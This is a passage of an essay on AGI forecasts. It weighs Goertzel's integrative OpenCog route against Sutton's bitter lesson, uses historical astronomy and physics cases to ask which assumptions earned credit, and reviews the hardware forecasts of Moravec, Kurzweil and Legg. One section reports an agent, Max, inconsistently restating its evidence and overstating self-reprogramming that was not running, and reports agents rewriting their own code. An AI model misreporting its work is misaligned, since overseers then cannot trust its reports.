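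This is very close to what Goertzel meant by cognitive synergy. It is also more tightly integrated than most agents, because Lean's verdicts end up changing the network's weights. The Riemann proof relied on a similar combination, and *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) attributes the proof's quick certification to independent machine checks. However, Lean itself does not learn, and few other fields have a comparable checker.

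Forecasters who said only that AGI would combine several techniques can reasonably claim some support from today's agents. Novamente's designers bet more specifically on a particular set of reasoning, learning and attention processes working on one shared store, and the leading agents do not work that way.

### The bitter lesson

In 2019, before these agents existed, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results), wrote what has become the standard reply. His short essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. Chess researchers put a great deal of expert understanding into their programs, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion mainly by searching an enormous number of positions. In speech recognition, statistical methods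 overtook programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Go and computer vision followed a similar pattern. Each time, building in knowledge helped at first and satisfied researchers, but then progress levelled off. Sutton recommended search and learning because both keep improving with more computation.

Someone who accepts this will say that an agent's general ability comes from its trained network and that the other parts contribute little. The difficulty of replacing the network supports this view. GPT-2, a model from 2019, would fail at almost everything even with the best agent software of 2026. Today's best models can do a great deal with just a simple loop and a command line.

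Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes similar evidence from a benchmark, MirrorCode. An AI has to rebuild a whole program by running it and observing what it does, without seeing its source code. The programs include a configuration language of 61,000 lines. The benchmark's developers found that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could have rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Command lines and code interpreters were already common then, so better models probably account for most of the improvement.

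Goertzel's counterexample is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code leaked. He told Shapira that it contained 600,000 lines of "neural-symbolic hackery" in addition to the language model. But the line count is weak evidence, because any commercial product needs a lot of code for permissions, display and error handling. OmegaClaw's control loop needs only about 200 lines. ARC-AGI-3 is a stronger example for his side. The AGI Society noted that Astra did far better on it when OpenAI's software preserved its reasoning between moves. The added memory clearly mattered, but it stored the network's own reasoning.

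Goertzel also distinguishes a weak form of the bitter lesson from a strong one. The weak form is that AGI needs a lot of computation, which he says most AGI researchers already knew. The strong form is that scale is all you need. He rejects it because today's software is not just the software of twenty years ago running on bigger machines. He is right about that, but the transformer and most later improvements are better general ways of training and running networks. They do not divide the mind into designed faculties, so they support Sutton's side of the argument more than OpenCog's.

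Sutton's examples count less clearly against OpenCog itself. OpenCog evolved programs, which is a form of search, a method Sutton favours, and it was never mainly a store of hand-entered facts. Its designers did build in a theory of which processes a mind needs and how they should work together. Sutton warned against that too, because he thinks minds are too complicated for us to design their contents, but chess and speech programs are only indirect evidence on that point. Nor does Sutton think the success of language models settles the argument. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that they might become another case of the bitter lesson, because they depend so heavily on human text, and that systems learning from their own experience could overtake them.

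### What Hyperon has shown

Goertzel now gives language models a supporting role in AGI. He told Shapira that a model could serve as an "amazing knowledge oracle" for a system whose main cognitive loop lay elsewhere. This puts him between Gary Marcus, who thinks language models are the wrong approach, and those who expect scaling and a few additions to be enough. His main technical objection is that networks tend to lose old abilities when they train on new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Companies avoid it by freezing the weights after training. Goertzel thinks this makes commercial sense but will not lead to AGI, which should learn and reason at the same time, as a brain does.

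OpenCog Hyperon is Goertzel's attempt to build the rest of the system. He and his colleagues wrote in 2023 that they believed its design had the breadth to reach human-level AGI and beyond. In November 2025 the ASI Alliance, a coalition that Goertzel leads, released a first alpha version. It announced two milestones, fast and scalable versions of Hyperon's knowledge store, the Atomspace, and of its programming language, MeTTa. These tools are useful, but their speed is not evidence that the theory of mind behind Hyperon is correct.

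The most interesting demonstration so far is a conversation with an OmegaClaw agent named Max Botnick. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel recounts giving Max a 30-page mathematical paper he had written with the help of several language models, on when honesty benefits an intelligent agent. Max objected that the argument assumed an agent could detect its own dishonesty, and cited an earlier audit in which Max had failed to notice that some of its beliefs about itself were inflated. Goertzel agreed and added a section on compulsory checks between parts of an agent's memory. Max then matched the new terms in the paper to parts of its own software.

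The objection was a good one, but an ordinary language model might well have made it. Goertzel did not report giving the same paper and notes to a model without the Hyperon parts, so we can't tell what those parts contributed. Max also changed its evidence, writing first that a colleague's challenge had exposed five inflated beliefs out of seven, and later that the colleague had caught two out of seven. In his subtitle, Goertzel describes the agent as reprogramming itself as a result of the discussion, but when he asked a few days later, Max answered that the new checks were not yet running in its continuous loop.

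Goertzel says that Max is not human-level AGI, and he calls its symbolic layer "thin but real". Sutton's supporters describe the added parts in other agents in much the same way. OmegaClaw agents also have the unusual ability to rewrite their own code while running, but Goertzel told Shapira that they sometimes disabled themselves this way, and his team now has them try changes on a copy first. As of late 2026, Hyperon has produced working infrastructure and an intriguing agent, but no published result in which its designed components clearly outperform a language model with ordinary tools.

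### What would show the integrative route was right

In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, written in the summer of 2026, Goertzel proposes a sensible way to find out whether the route was wrong. He suggests adding one mechanism at a time to a group of OmegaClaw agents, comparing the old and new versions under equal conditions, and keeping the mechanism only if it helps. He admits that twenty mechanisms might work well together when any nineteen of them would not, but he expects a good component to improve some measurable abilities even before the others are in place. That expectation is a real concession, because it means a half-built system can provide evidence against the theory.

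The plan also includes a direct test for synergy. With two mechanisms, X and Y, the researchers would test four versions of the agent: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. If *f* is the score, the synergy is

*S* = *f*(X and Y) − *f*(X) − *f*(Y) + *f*(neither)

Suppose the basic agent solves 40% of a set of new problems, 45% with process X added, and 47% with process Y added. If the two gains simply added up, the agent with both would solve 52%. If it solved 60% instead, the synergy would be eight percentage points. Goertzel's theory predicts large positive synergy on many kinds of problem, especially those where each process gets stuck on its own.

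A fair test would compare the system with the same language model, given ordinary memory and tools and the same computing budget. Otherwise a good result might show only that language models benefit from tools, which hardly anyone disputes. Goertzel's standards are fairly strict. He wants to see the weakest abilities improve, the gains hold on unfamiliar problems, and the system need less human help. One impressive demonstration, such as the conversation with Max, would not be enough for him. But his team did not yet have the set of tests when he wrote, and he acknowledged that the mechanisms might fail to work together.

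Sutton's argument is a reason to require also that the advantage last when both systems get a better network. Developers have often added components to language models and then dropped them when the next model could do the job alone. If Hyperon's logic engines helped the models of 2028 as much as those of 2026, that would be strong evidence that designed components have a lasting place in AGI. But the system would still rely on a scaled neural network. To vindicate the route that Novamente's designers had in mind, the designed components would have to supply most of the general ability, for example by matching the best agents of the day with only a small language model or none.

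## Which assumptions the dates rested on

If a forecaster derived a date from the integrative route and the route failed, the date has no support left, even if AGI arrives on time. But another forecaster may have believed in the same route and derived the date from something else. Removing the belief about the route from a forecaster's reasoning shows which case applies. If the remaining reasoning no longer gives the same date, the belief was a working assumption. Otherwise, the belief was idle, and the route's failure should not count against the date.

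Suppose a friend says she will arrive at six because her train leaves at two and takes four hours. The railway cancels the train, but a neighbour happens to offer her a lift and she still arrives at six. If the timetable was her only reason for saying six, she was right by luck. But if she said six because dinner was at six and she planned to leave early enough to get there however she travelled, her prediction didn't depend on the train, and she deserves credit for being punctual.

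### A date from a project plan

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", the singularity being the point at which superhuman AI transforms the world. Three years later he told another audience that he had only seven years left, though, as The New Atlantis (2009) reported, the ten years had assumed that people really tried. He explained more of his thinking in a talk published in between. Goertzel (2007), in *Brain Modeling versus Computer Science Approaches to AGI*, gave a different date for each of three routes:

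| Route to AGI | Goertzel's date | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| His own system, Novamente | Five years away, so about 2012 | Enough funding, and everything going right |
| Computer-science methods in general | 2020 | A concerted effort to fund the field |
| Emulating the human brain | Around 2040 | Neuroscientists learning how higher thought works |

He had more or less applied the deletion test to his own forecast. He expected AGI to take eight years longer without Novamente, and another twenty without any computer-science method.

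The Novamente date came from a project plan. Goertzel said that his team had written perhaps 40% of the system since 2001, mostly in its spare time, and that three people had just started working on it full time. At the old pace the other 60% would have taken about nine years, so five years with proper funding was not an absurd estimate for the programming. But to treat that as a date for AGI, Goertzel also had to assume that the design was right, since otherwise the team would only have finished a large piece of software.

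The 2020 date is harder to test because Goertzel gave no calculation for it. He told the audience that he had no time to explain his reasoning, and that 2020 had "a nice ring to it". The computer-science methods he had in mind took inspiration from cognitive science and used algorithms and architectures from computer science, without copying the brain in detail. Deep learning arguably fits that description. If so, the forecast was broad enough to include the route that AI took, and the error was in the date, unless the lack of a concerted effort excuses it.

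Goertzel's ten-year date fails along with his route to AGI. To say that AGI needed ten years of effort and not fifty, he needed some idea of how much work was left, and the only work he had measured was on his own design. A defender could say that the date rested on the assumption of effort, and that Goertzel would have been happy with any design that succeeded. But effort alone doesn't determine how long a problem will take to solve. People have tried very hard to cure Alzheimer's disease for much longer than ten years without succeeding.

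### A date from a trend

A forecast based on hardware trends may not depend on an assumption about the technical route to AGI. Suppose a forecaster in 2005 believes that AGI needs 10,000 times the computing power a research group can afford, and that affordable computing power doubles every 18 months. Growing 10,000-fold takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, doublings, which is about 20 years, so the forecaster predicts AGI in 2025. The forecaster also predicts that the software will be an integrative cognitive architecture, but the date doesn't depend on that prediction. The roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg all made calculations of broadly this kind.

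The choice of method can still affect the date through the figure of 10,000. If the forecaster got that figure by estimating how much computation one particular architecture would use, another method might need ten times as much, which would make the date five years later. The forecaster must also assume that somebody will have suitable software by the time the hardware is ready. Without this assumption, 2025 is only the earliest year in which AGI could arrive. The assumption is also a belief about method, though a much weaker one than confidence in a particular design.

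### Forecasts that cite both

Some forecasters cite faster computers for the date and an architecture for the method. If AGI needs both enough hardware and a working design, it can arrive only when both are ready:

AGI date = the later of *H* and *D*

The forecast is the later of *H*, the year the hardware becomes sufficient, and *D*, the year the design is finished. If *H* is 2025 and *D* is 2012, the forecast is 2025, and replacing the original design with a different one doesn't change it as long as the replacement is ready by 2025. If *H* is 2007 and *D* is 2012, the forecast is 2012 and depends entirely on the design.

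In 2007, Goertzel and Pennachin thought computers were only just becoming powerful enough for AGI, so *H* is roughly 2007. The hardware trend was Goertzel's reason for thinking AGI had become possible, but he added years after that for building and teaching the system.

Goertzel took hardware-led forecasts seriously. In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), he concluded that Kurzweil had described one plausible scenario, in which human-level AI first comes from emulating the brain. But when Goertzel dated brain emulation to around 2040 in his talk, his stated reason was that nobody understood higher cognition, not that computers were too slow. So the hardware trend can't justify giving him credit for his dates. Another forecaster who cited the same trend and the same architecture might deserve credit if their dates depended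 on when the hardware would be ready.

### Credit for the parts of a theory

Philosophers of science have a similar problem with old theories that made good predictions but turned out to be false. Scientific realists say that success is evidence of truth, because it would be a miracle if a badly mistaken theory kept getting things right. Larry Laudan argued in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) that success is poor evidence of truth. He listed theories that scientists had once found successful and later rejected, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston theory of chemistry, and the caloric theory, which treated heat as a substance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Laudan reckoned that for every highly successful theory whose basic entities we still believe in, there were half a dozen whose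 entities we don't.

Stathis Psillos argued in 1999 that a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory that produced it. Under his criterion, which applies the deletion test to theories, a hypothesis deserves credit for a correct prediction if the theory's other assumptions do not yield the prediction without it and no other available hypothesis could replace it. The caloric theory, for example, correctly predicted the speed of sound in air. Psillos argued that the theory's successes did not depend on the claim that heat is a substance, because weaker assumptions were enough.

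Timothy Lyons objected that the existence of a substitute is irrelevant to whether scientists actually used *H*. Vickers, in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, suggested looking for the substitute inside *H* itself. For example, the claim that the passengers are 50 kg too heavy contains the weaker claim that they are too heavy. If the weaker claim is enough for the prediction, only the weaker claim should get credit.

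Goertzel's belief that Novamente would work implies a weaker one, that some computer-science design would work. The weaker belief may well prove true, but it gives no basis for predicting "five years", which depended on Novamente itself working.

Vickers also distinguishes between beliefs that scientists use to derive a result and beliefs that only inspire them. Eighteenth-century telescope makers struggled with coloured fringes, which appear because a lens bends each colour by a different amount. Chester Moor Hall and John Dollond thought the human eye avoided these fringes by passing light through two different materials, so each tried a lens made from two kinds of glass. It worked, although they were wrong about the eye, which does produce fringes, which the brain then removes. They had to design the lens from the properties of the glass, so their mistaken belief gave them the idea but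 was not part of the derivation. Similarly, some AGI forecasters may have taken the subject seriously because of a favourite architecture but based their dates on something else.

### Neptune, Pluto and the hydrogen atom

Astronomers had known for decades that Uranus was straying from its expected path. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. Johann Gottfried Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest, in Berlin, found Neptune on the first night they looked, about one degree from the predicted position. Most of the predicted orbit was wrong, however. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, gives both sets of figures:

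| | Le Verrier's prediction | Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from the Sun at discovery | 325° 58′ | 326° 57′ |
| Average distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | 36.15 | 30.11 |
| Time to orbit the Sun | 217.4 years | 164.8 years |
| Eccentricity of the orbit (circle = 0) | 0.108 | 0.009 |
| Mass (Sun = 1) | 0.00011 | 0.00005 |

Benjamin Peirce, an astronomer at Harvard, was unfair to Le Verrier when he called the discovery of Neptune a "happy accident". Le Verrier had started from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun, which put the next planet much too far out. But a heavy planet far away can pull on Uranus about as hard as a lighter one nearby. Because Le Verrier adjusted the planet's mass and orbit until they matched Uranus's observed movements, he got a mass that was too high, which offset the error in distance.

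The predicted direction depended much less on the assumed distance. An outer planet pulls Uranus forward until Uranus overtakes it, and backward afterwards, so the timing of the change shows roughly where the planet is. If Le Verrier's distance is replaced with the true one, a lighter planet in almost the same direction explains the observations. Without Newton's law of gravity, or without the unseen planet, there is no prediction. The astronomer John Herschel defended Le Verrier in a similar way, calling the axis and eccentricity of an orbit "intellectual objects" that help us to picture it (quoted in MacTutor's *Le Verrier*).

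Le Verrier still deserves little credit for the orbit. The planet he predicted would have taken 53 years longer than Neptune to go round the Sun, so after one full orbit of Neptune, his predicted position would have been about a quarter of an orbit behind. Likewise, a forecaster might be right about the date of AGI for good reasons and still be badly wrong about what happens next.

Percival Lowell, an American astronomer, tried to repeat Le Verrier's success. He used the small irregularities that remained in Uranus's movements to predict a planet seven times as massive as Earth and 43 times as far from the Sun. He first expected to find it in the constellation of Libra and later in or near Gemini, according to EBSCO's *Lowell Predicts the Existence of Pluto*. In 1930, after Lowell's death, Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto at Lowell's observatory, about six degrees from the predicted place. Most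 astronomers accepted it as Lowell's planet because the match seemed too close to be a coincidence (Alexander 2005).

But it was a coincidence. Astronomers first measured Pluto's mass in 1978, after discovering its moon, and the American Astronomical Society (2017) gives the result as 0.2% of Earth's. Lowell's figure was about 3,500 times too high. He had assumed that his planet's pull caused the irregularities, but Tombaugh told the Academy of Achievement that they were small enough for people to question whether they were real. They disappeared once astronomers had a better figure for Neptune's mass. Without that assumption, Lowell had no reason to prefer Gemini to anywhere else along the path of the planets.

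Ernest Brown of Yale doubted Lowell's prediction of Pluto from the start. According to Time's *Science*, Brown said that Pluto would have been 40 degrees from Lowell's predicted path in 1900 and 90 degrees from it in 1875. The prediction therefore matched in 1930 but not in the decades when the planet was supposed to be disturbing Uranus. AGI dates need the same check. If a forecaster's reasoning also implied that AI would have certain abilities by 2012, and it had nothing like them, then a match in the late 2020s is poor evidence that the reasoning was sound. Goertzel's plan for Novamente does badly on this check.

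The hydrogen atom is a more difficult case. Hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, which appear as lines in its spectrum, and a good instrument shows that each line is really several lines very close together. In 1916 the German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld derived a formula for the electron's energy that accounts for this "fine structure":

*E* = *mc*² × [1 + (α*Z*)² / (*n* + √(*k*² − (α*Z*)²))²]^(−1/2)

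Here *m* is the electron's mass, *c* is the speed of light, *Z* is the number of protons (one for hydrogen), α is about 1/137, and *n* and *k* are whole numbers that specify the orbit. For hydrogen's second energy level, the formula gives two values that differ by only about 1/75,000 of the energy binding the electron to the atom.

Sommerfeld got the formula by treating the electron as a tiny planet that moves in an ellipse and grows heavier as it speeds up, as relativity requires. Physicists gave up such orbits in the 1920s. He also left out electron spin, which physicists now regard as the cause of the fine structure. Yet in 1928 Paul Dirac's quantum mechanics, which includes spin but no orbits, gave exactly the same formula. Vickers, in *Sommerfeld's Miracle*, quotes the physicist Ralph Kronig, who thought it "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics".

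The usual explanation is that two errors cancelled. Sommerfeld ignored the electron's wave behaviour and its spin, and the two omissions happened to have equal and opposite effects. If so, his success was luck. Vickers (2010), in *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, thought realists had no good answer because it was almost certainly impossible to explain the formula by any truth in Sommerfeld's assumptions. He later changed his mind, and Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, argues that the old and new theories share enough mathematical structure to explain why they agree.

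Part of Vickers's argument is a test for cancelling errors. If two errors cancel, correcting only one should spoil the answer. He tried this on the simpler version of the old theory, which leaves out relativity. He replaced its rules for the allowed orbits with more modern ones, which add one half to each of the whole numbers, and the energies came out the same. So the mistake in the rules had not been cancelling another error. This does not settle the question for the full formula, because nobody can remove spin from Dirac's theory to see what difference it makes.

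Errors could easily cancel in an AGI forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicted in 2006 that a clever design and a modest budget would produce AGI by 2028, and AGI does arrive that year, but only because companies unexpectedly spent the thousand times as much money it required. The forecaster was too optimistic about the difficulty and too pessimistic about the spending. Had they known the true cost in 2006, but not that companies would pay it, they would have given a much later date.

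### Choosing the assumptions afterwards

The main objection to the deletion test is that people can easily pick the working assumptions once they know the result. Kyle Stanford raised this objection against Psillos in 2006. Realists decide that the parts of an old theory that survive in present-day science were true, then credit those same parts with the old theory's success. The two judgements are almost bound to agree, because both come from what we believe now.

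Defenders of the AGI movement could likewise conclude in hindsight that its dates must have depended on computing power, because they can see that computing power mattered enormously and OpenCog did not. If OpenCog had produced an AGI in 2020, I suspect few of them would have called its architecture incidental.

Psillos replied in 2009 that people can study the reasons for an old theory's success as a matter of history, without asking what replaced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Einstein, who assumed that Newton's theory explained 531 arcseconds per century of the gradual shift in Mercury's orbit. He could identify Newton's law of attraction as a source of that success without relying on his own theory.

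Forecasters' working assumptions are best identified from what they wrote at the time. The dispute over who predicted Neptune's position shows why. After the planet was discovered, British astronomers announced that the mathematician John Couch Adams had predicted its position about nine months before Le Verrier. Adams had published nothing about it. The note offered as proof had only a vague date, in different handwriting from the rest, and the positions he suggested during the British search varied by about 20 degrees. Krajnović credits Le Verrier with the prediction, since he had published his reasoning and his answer before anyone found the planet.

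The best evidence of which assumptions a date rested on is a written calculation, because anyone can redo it without a given assumption and see whether the date changes. A conditional forecast is also good evidence, such as Goertzel's forecast of 2020 by one route and 2040 by another. Revisions can help too, because a forecaster who lost faith in a design but kept the date probably hadn't based the date on that design.

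A forecaster's opinion about which assumptions mattered is weaker evidence, even if it dates from the time, because scientists have often misjudged which parts of their own theories were responsible for the success, as Stanford pointed out. Vickers recommends working backwards from the prediction and keeping only the assumptions each step needs. Novamente's date of 2012 came from an estimate of five years, which depended on having enough funding to finish the design. Finishing it mattered only if the design would produce a mind. Goertzel did not give his reasons for the 2020 date, so it can hardly be traced back at all.

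When the record doesn't show whether a forecaster's date depended on the expected route to AGI, a scorer should mark this as unknown and not guess in the forecaster's favour. This applies to much of the AGI-09 survey. If a respondent expected a machine to pass the Turing test in 2040 and preferred integrative designs, those two answers don't show whether the year came from the designs, from hardware trends or from conversations with colleagues.

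## Forecasts that bet on computing power

Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg published far more of their reasoning than the people who answered the AGI-09 survey, so it is easier to see what their dates depended on. All three extended the trend in computing power into the 2020s. Moravec and Kurzweil also estimated how much computation a human brain performs and when an affordable machine would match it. All three thought that fast machines would also need the right software, but they had different ideas about where it would come from.

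### Moravec's calculation

Moravec built robots at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow even for simple stereo vision. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec decided that the main obstacle was speed, and tried to work out how fast a human-level machine would need to be.

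Moravec explained his method most fully in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), an article for a futurist journal. He started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs do a similar job, so he could ask how many computer instructions it would take to replace the retina. He measured speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second.

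| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The retina looks for edges and movement at about 1 million points, 10 times a second | 10 million detections per second |
| A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection | 1 billion instructions per second (1,000 MIPS) |
| The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume | 100 trillion instructions per second (100 million MIPS) |

He then needed a date. In 1998 the computers that robotics researchers used ran at about 500 MIPS, so they had to become 200,000 times faster at a similar price. That takes log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6, doublings. Moravec reported three different doubling times for computing power per dollar, and they give quite different dates:

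| Doubling time | When Moravec observed it | Date for 100 million MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | From the war to the 1970s | 2033 |
| 18 months | The 1980s | 2024 |
| 1 year | The late 1990s | 2015 or 2016 |

Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach the target in the 2020s. He said this followed from the rate of growth at the time, but the date fits the rate of the 1980s better than the yearly doubling he had just reported. He seems to have wisely left a margin for error.

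In January 2025 Nvidia released a graphics card, the RTX 5090, that performs about 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second. It cost $1,999, roughly equal to $1,000 in 1998. Between 500 MIPS in 1998 and this card, speed doubled 17.6 times in 27 years, or once every 18 months. The comparison is generous, since the card needs a computer around it and reaches that speed only on work it can split into thousands of parallel parts, but neural network computations can be split this way. This was an excellent forecast of hardware prices 27 years ahead.

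The brain estimate is much shakier. Moravec tested it against Deep Blue, which did the work of a 3 million MIPS machine when it beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. That is one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured this, so the test shows only that the estimate isn't absurd. Anders Sandberg, who responded alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that the retina is flat and highly specialised and may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. Sandberg's own rough estimate, based on the signals passing between groups of cells in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, was 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

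Hardware forecasts assume exponential growth, so a large error in estimating the brain's computing power changes the date little. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a hundredfold error moves the date by only ten years. A forecaster can therefore get the decade right with a bad estimate of the brain.

### What Moravec expected by 2010

Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* contains an earlier version of the calculation, and people still disagree about what he predicted. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) opens with an invented conversation in which Moravec, in 1988, predicts strong AI around 2010. If Moravec did predict that, his date was much too early.

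In the comments under the essay, Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have updated his argument by 1998, after ten more years had made the 2010 date look less likely. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that this was uncharitable and probably rested on a misreading, and quoted the sentence he thought had been misread. In it, Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10 teraops (10 trillion operations per second). If the trend continued, he expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach that speed before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to reach it by 2030. That forecast was about hardware and its price, and *Mind Children* gave a separate date for AI itself. Moravec opened the book by predicting that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, or by 2038, in a sentence that Kirkus Reviews quoted in 1988.

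Moravec's 1998 article explains the gap between the two dates. He thought the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, but that nobody would use a $20 million machine to produce one imitation human when millions of real ones were available, so AI would have to wait until computing power was cheap. Yudkowsky therefore misreads the 2010 date, which was for a sufficiently powerful supercomputer.

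Computers reached 10 trillion operations per second earlier than Yudkowsky forecast. He expected the first such machine in 2008, but Moravec reports that several supercomputers had passed that speed by the early 2000s, and that Virginia Tech did so in 2004 for about $6 million by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers.

Moravec has a less flattering record if his earlier forecasts count too. His own history of them, together with what he published in 1988 and later, gives this sequence:

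| When he forecast | Operations per second for a brain | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | Enough hardware in about ten years, with a project on the scale of Apollo |
| Late 1970s | About 1 trillion | Enough hardware in about twenty years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A big enough supercomputer before 2010; human-level robots common by 2038 |
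| 1998 | 100 trillion | Cheap enough hardware in the 2020s |
| 1999 | 100 trillion | Human-level robots by 2040 |

Over 25 years, Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power grew a hundredfold, and his hardware date moved from the 1980s to the 2020s. The date moved partly because the Apollo project for AI never happened, and partly because he went from asking when a government could build the machine to asking when anyone could afford it. His forecasts from 1988 onwards are much more stable. Still, anyone who credits him for the 1998 date should also count his forecasts from the 1970s as attempts at the same problem.

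### Moravec on software

Moravec had some evidence that suitable programs would appear soon after the hardware. At 1 MIPS, vision programs could follow a white line. At 10 MIPS they could track patches of grey well enough to guide a cruise missile, and at 100 MIPS they could follow a road. Programs for reading print and recognising speech had improved in much the same way. He attributed AI's poor record to the computers available to its researchers, which had stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computing became far cheaper over those years, but the money for each researcher's machine fell just as fast.

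Hanson, an economist, thought these examples were a biased sample. Many AI researchers had avoided vision and speech because those fields obviously needed fast computers. They had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and faster hardware might do little for those. Hanson also asked whether, by Moravec's logic, the field should fire most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

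Moravec answered with a small model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations would reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers sharing the same budget would each have a fast enough machine by year 14, but he doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in time. He concluded that computing power set the pace under the conditions of the day, and that AI also needed many people trying things.

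Moravec's route was bottom-up robotics. His *Rise of the Robots*, written in 1999, describes four generations of general-purpose robots. The first, due by 2010, would have the mind of a lizard and do simple chores such as dusting and taking out the rubbish. Later generations would have the computing power of a mouse, a monkey and finally a human, and would reason using descendants of theorem provers and expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules to jobs like medical diagnosis). He was not counting on neural networks, and said in his reply to Sandberg that more specialised ways of organising control and learning seemed much better for robots.

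This route did badly, and early enough to matter. Small robot vacuum cleaners did reach the shops, as Moravec had predicted, but nothing like his lizard-minded household robot existed in 2010. Lack of computing power was not the reason. Moravec allotted 5,000 MIPS to the lizard and 5 million to the monkey. By the end of 2009, according to figures in Legg's forecast of that year, a personal computer with two good graphics cards could do about 10 trillion operations per second, or 10 million MIPS. That was twice Moravec's figure for a monkey, yet no robot could do what a monkey does. Ernest Brown's complaint about the prediction of Pluto, that it matched in 1930 but not in the decades before, applies here too.

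But Moravec correctly expected learning to replace hand-written code as computers grew more powerful, because programs had acquired too many adjustable settings for a programmer to tune. He also saw that the learning had to be done only once. Big computers at the factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own, would work through large training sets, and the manufacturer would copy the results into vast numbers of cheaper machines. AI companies now work in almost exactly this way.

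Moravec did not follow this thought through. If a manufacturer can copy a trained program millions of times, a $20 million computer can produce more than one imitation human, so it makes sense to spend the money long before the hardware is cheap. Companies eventually saw this and spent far more than $20 million. Moravec's main reason for expecting a long delay between the first powerful supercomputer and AI was therefore mistaken. AI was delayed in the 2000s mostly because nobody knew how to train a very large network well.

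### Kurzweil and the copied brain

Kurzweil, an inventor who had made his name with machines that read printed text aloud, used a simpler estimate. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he multiplied the brain's 100 billion neurons by about 1,000 connections each, and each connection by 200 calculations per second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

This is 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil nevertheless expected a $1,000 computer to reach it around 2020, because he thought the growth of computing was itself speeding up. In 2001, according to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil put the date at 2023. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he reduced the requirement to about 10¹⁶ for a machine that reproduces what the brain does without simulating every neuron, and again predicted around 2020.

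These dates have passed, and $1,000 does not buy that much computing. The graphics card that met Moravec's target is about 200 times too slow for Kurzweil's 1999 figure, or around eleven years behind at 18 months per doubling. The gap is much smaller if we count the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use, but Kurzweil was still too optimistic about hardware.

His date for human-level AI was 2029 in both books, and the forecast is still unresolved. He expected the hardware about nine years earlier, so the hardware trend cannot have set the date. Under the rule that AGI arrives at the later of *H*, when the hardware is ready, and *D*, when the design is finished, his *H* was about 2020 and his *D* was 2029. He expected the design to come mainly from studying the brain. Better scanners would show how each region works, and researchers would write programs that do the same job,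 covering the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

Today's models use neural networks, which take some inspiration from the brain, but engineers didn't develop the transformer by scanning brains. Without the brain research, Kurzweil's argument gives 2020 as the earliest possible date, with no estimate of how much longer the software would take. If AGI arrives in 2029, he will deserve credit for insisting for thirty years that the hardware would be roughly ready by then, but much less for the exact year. Moravec's 2040 has a similar weakness, because it includes time for his generations of robots to develop after the hardware was ready.

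Kurzweil also trusted his graphs too far. Around 2004 Yudkowsky asked him why computing power should stay on its old curve for decades after human-level AI, when AIs would by then be doing the chip research. Kurzweil replied that their faster research was what would keep the curve on track. That is possible, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the speed-up were exactly the amount needed to continue the old trend.

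### Legg in 2009 and 2011

Legg is the most important of the three for judging the AGI movement, because he belonged to it and had suggested its name. By 2009 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a theoretical neuroscience centre in London, and he reviewed his predictions on his blog each December.

Legg's *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009) starts with a graph of the speed of the world's fastest supercomputers over fifty years. Legg expected the trend to continue to about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 and, even if it slowed, to 10²⁰ before 2030. But he did not compare these figures with the brain or calculate a date from them, so his was a hardware forecast in a looser sense than Moravec's. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More computing power would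 help with that search and allow less efficient algorithms.

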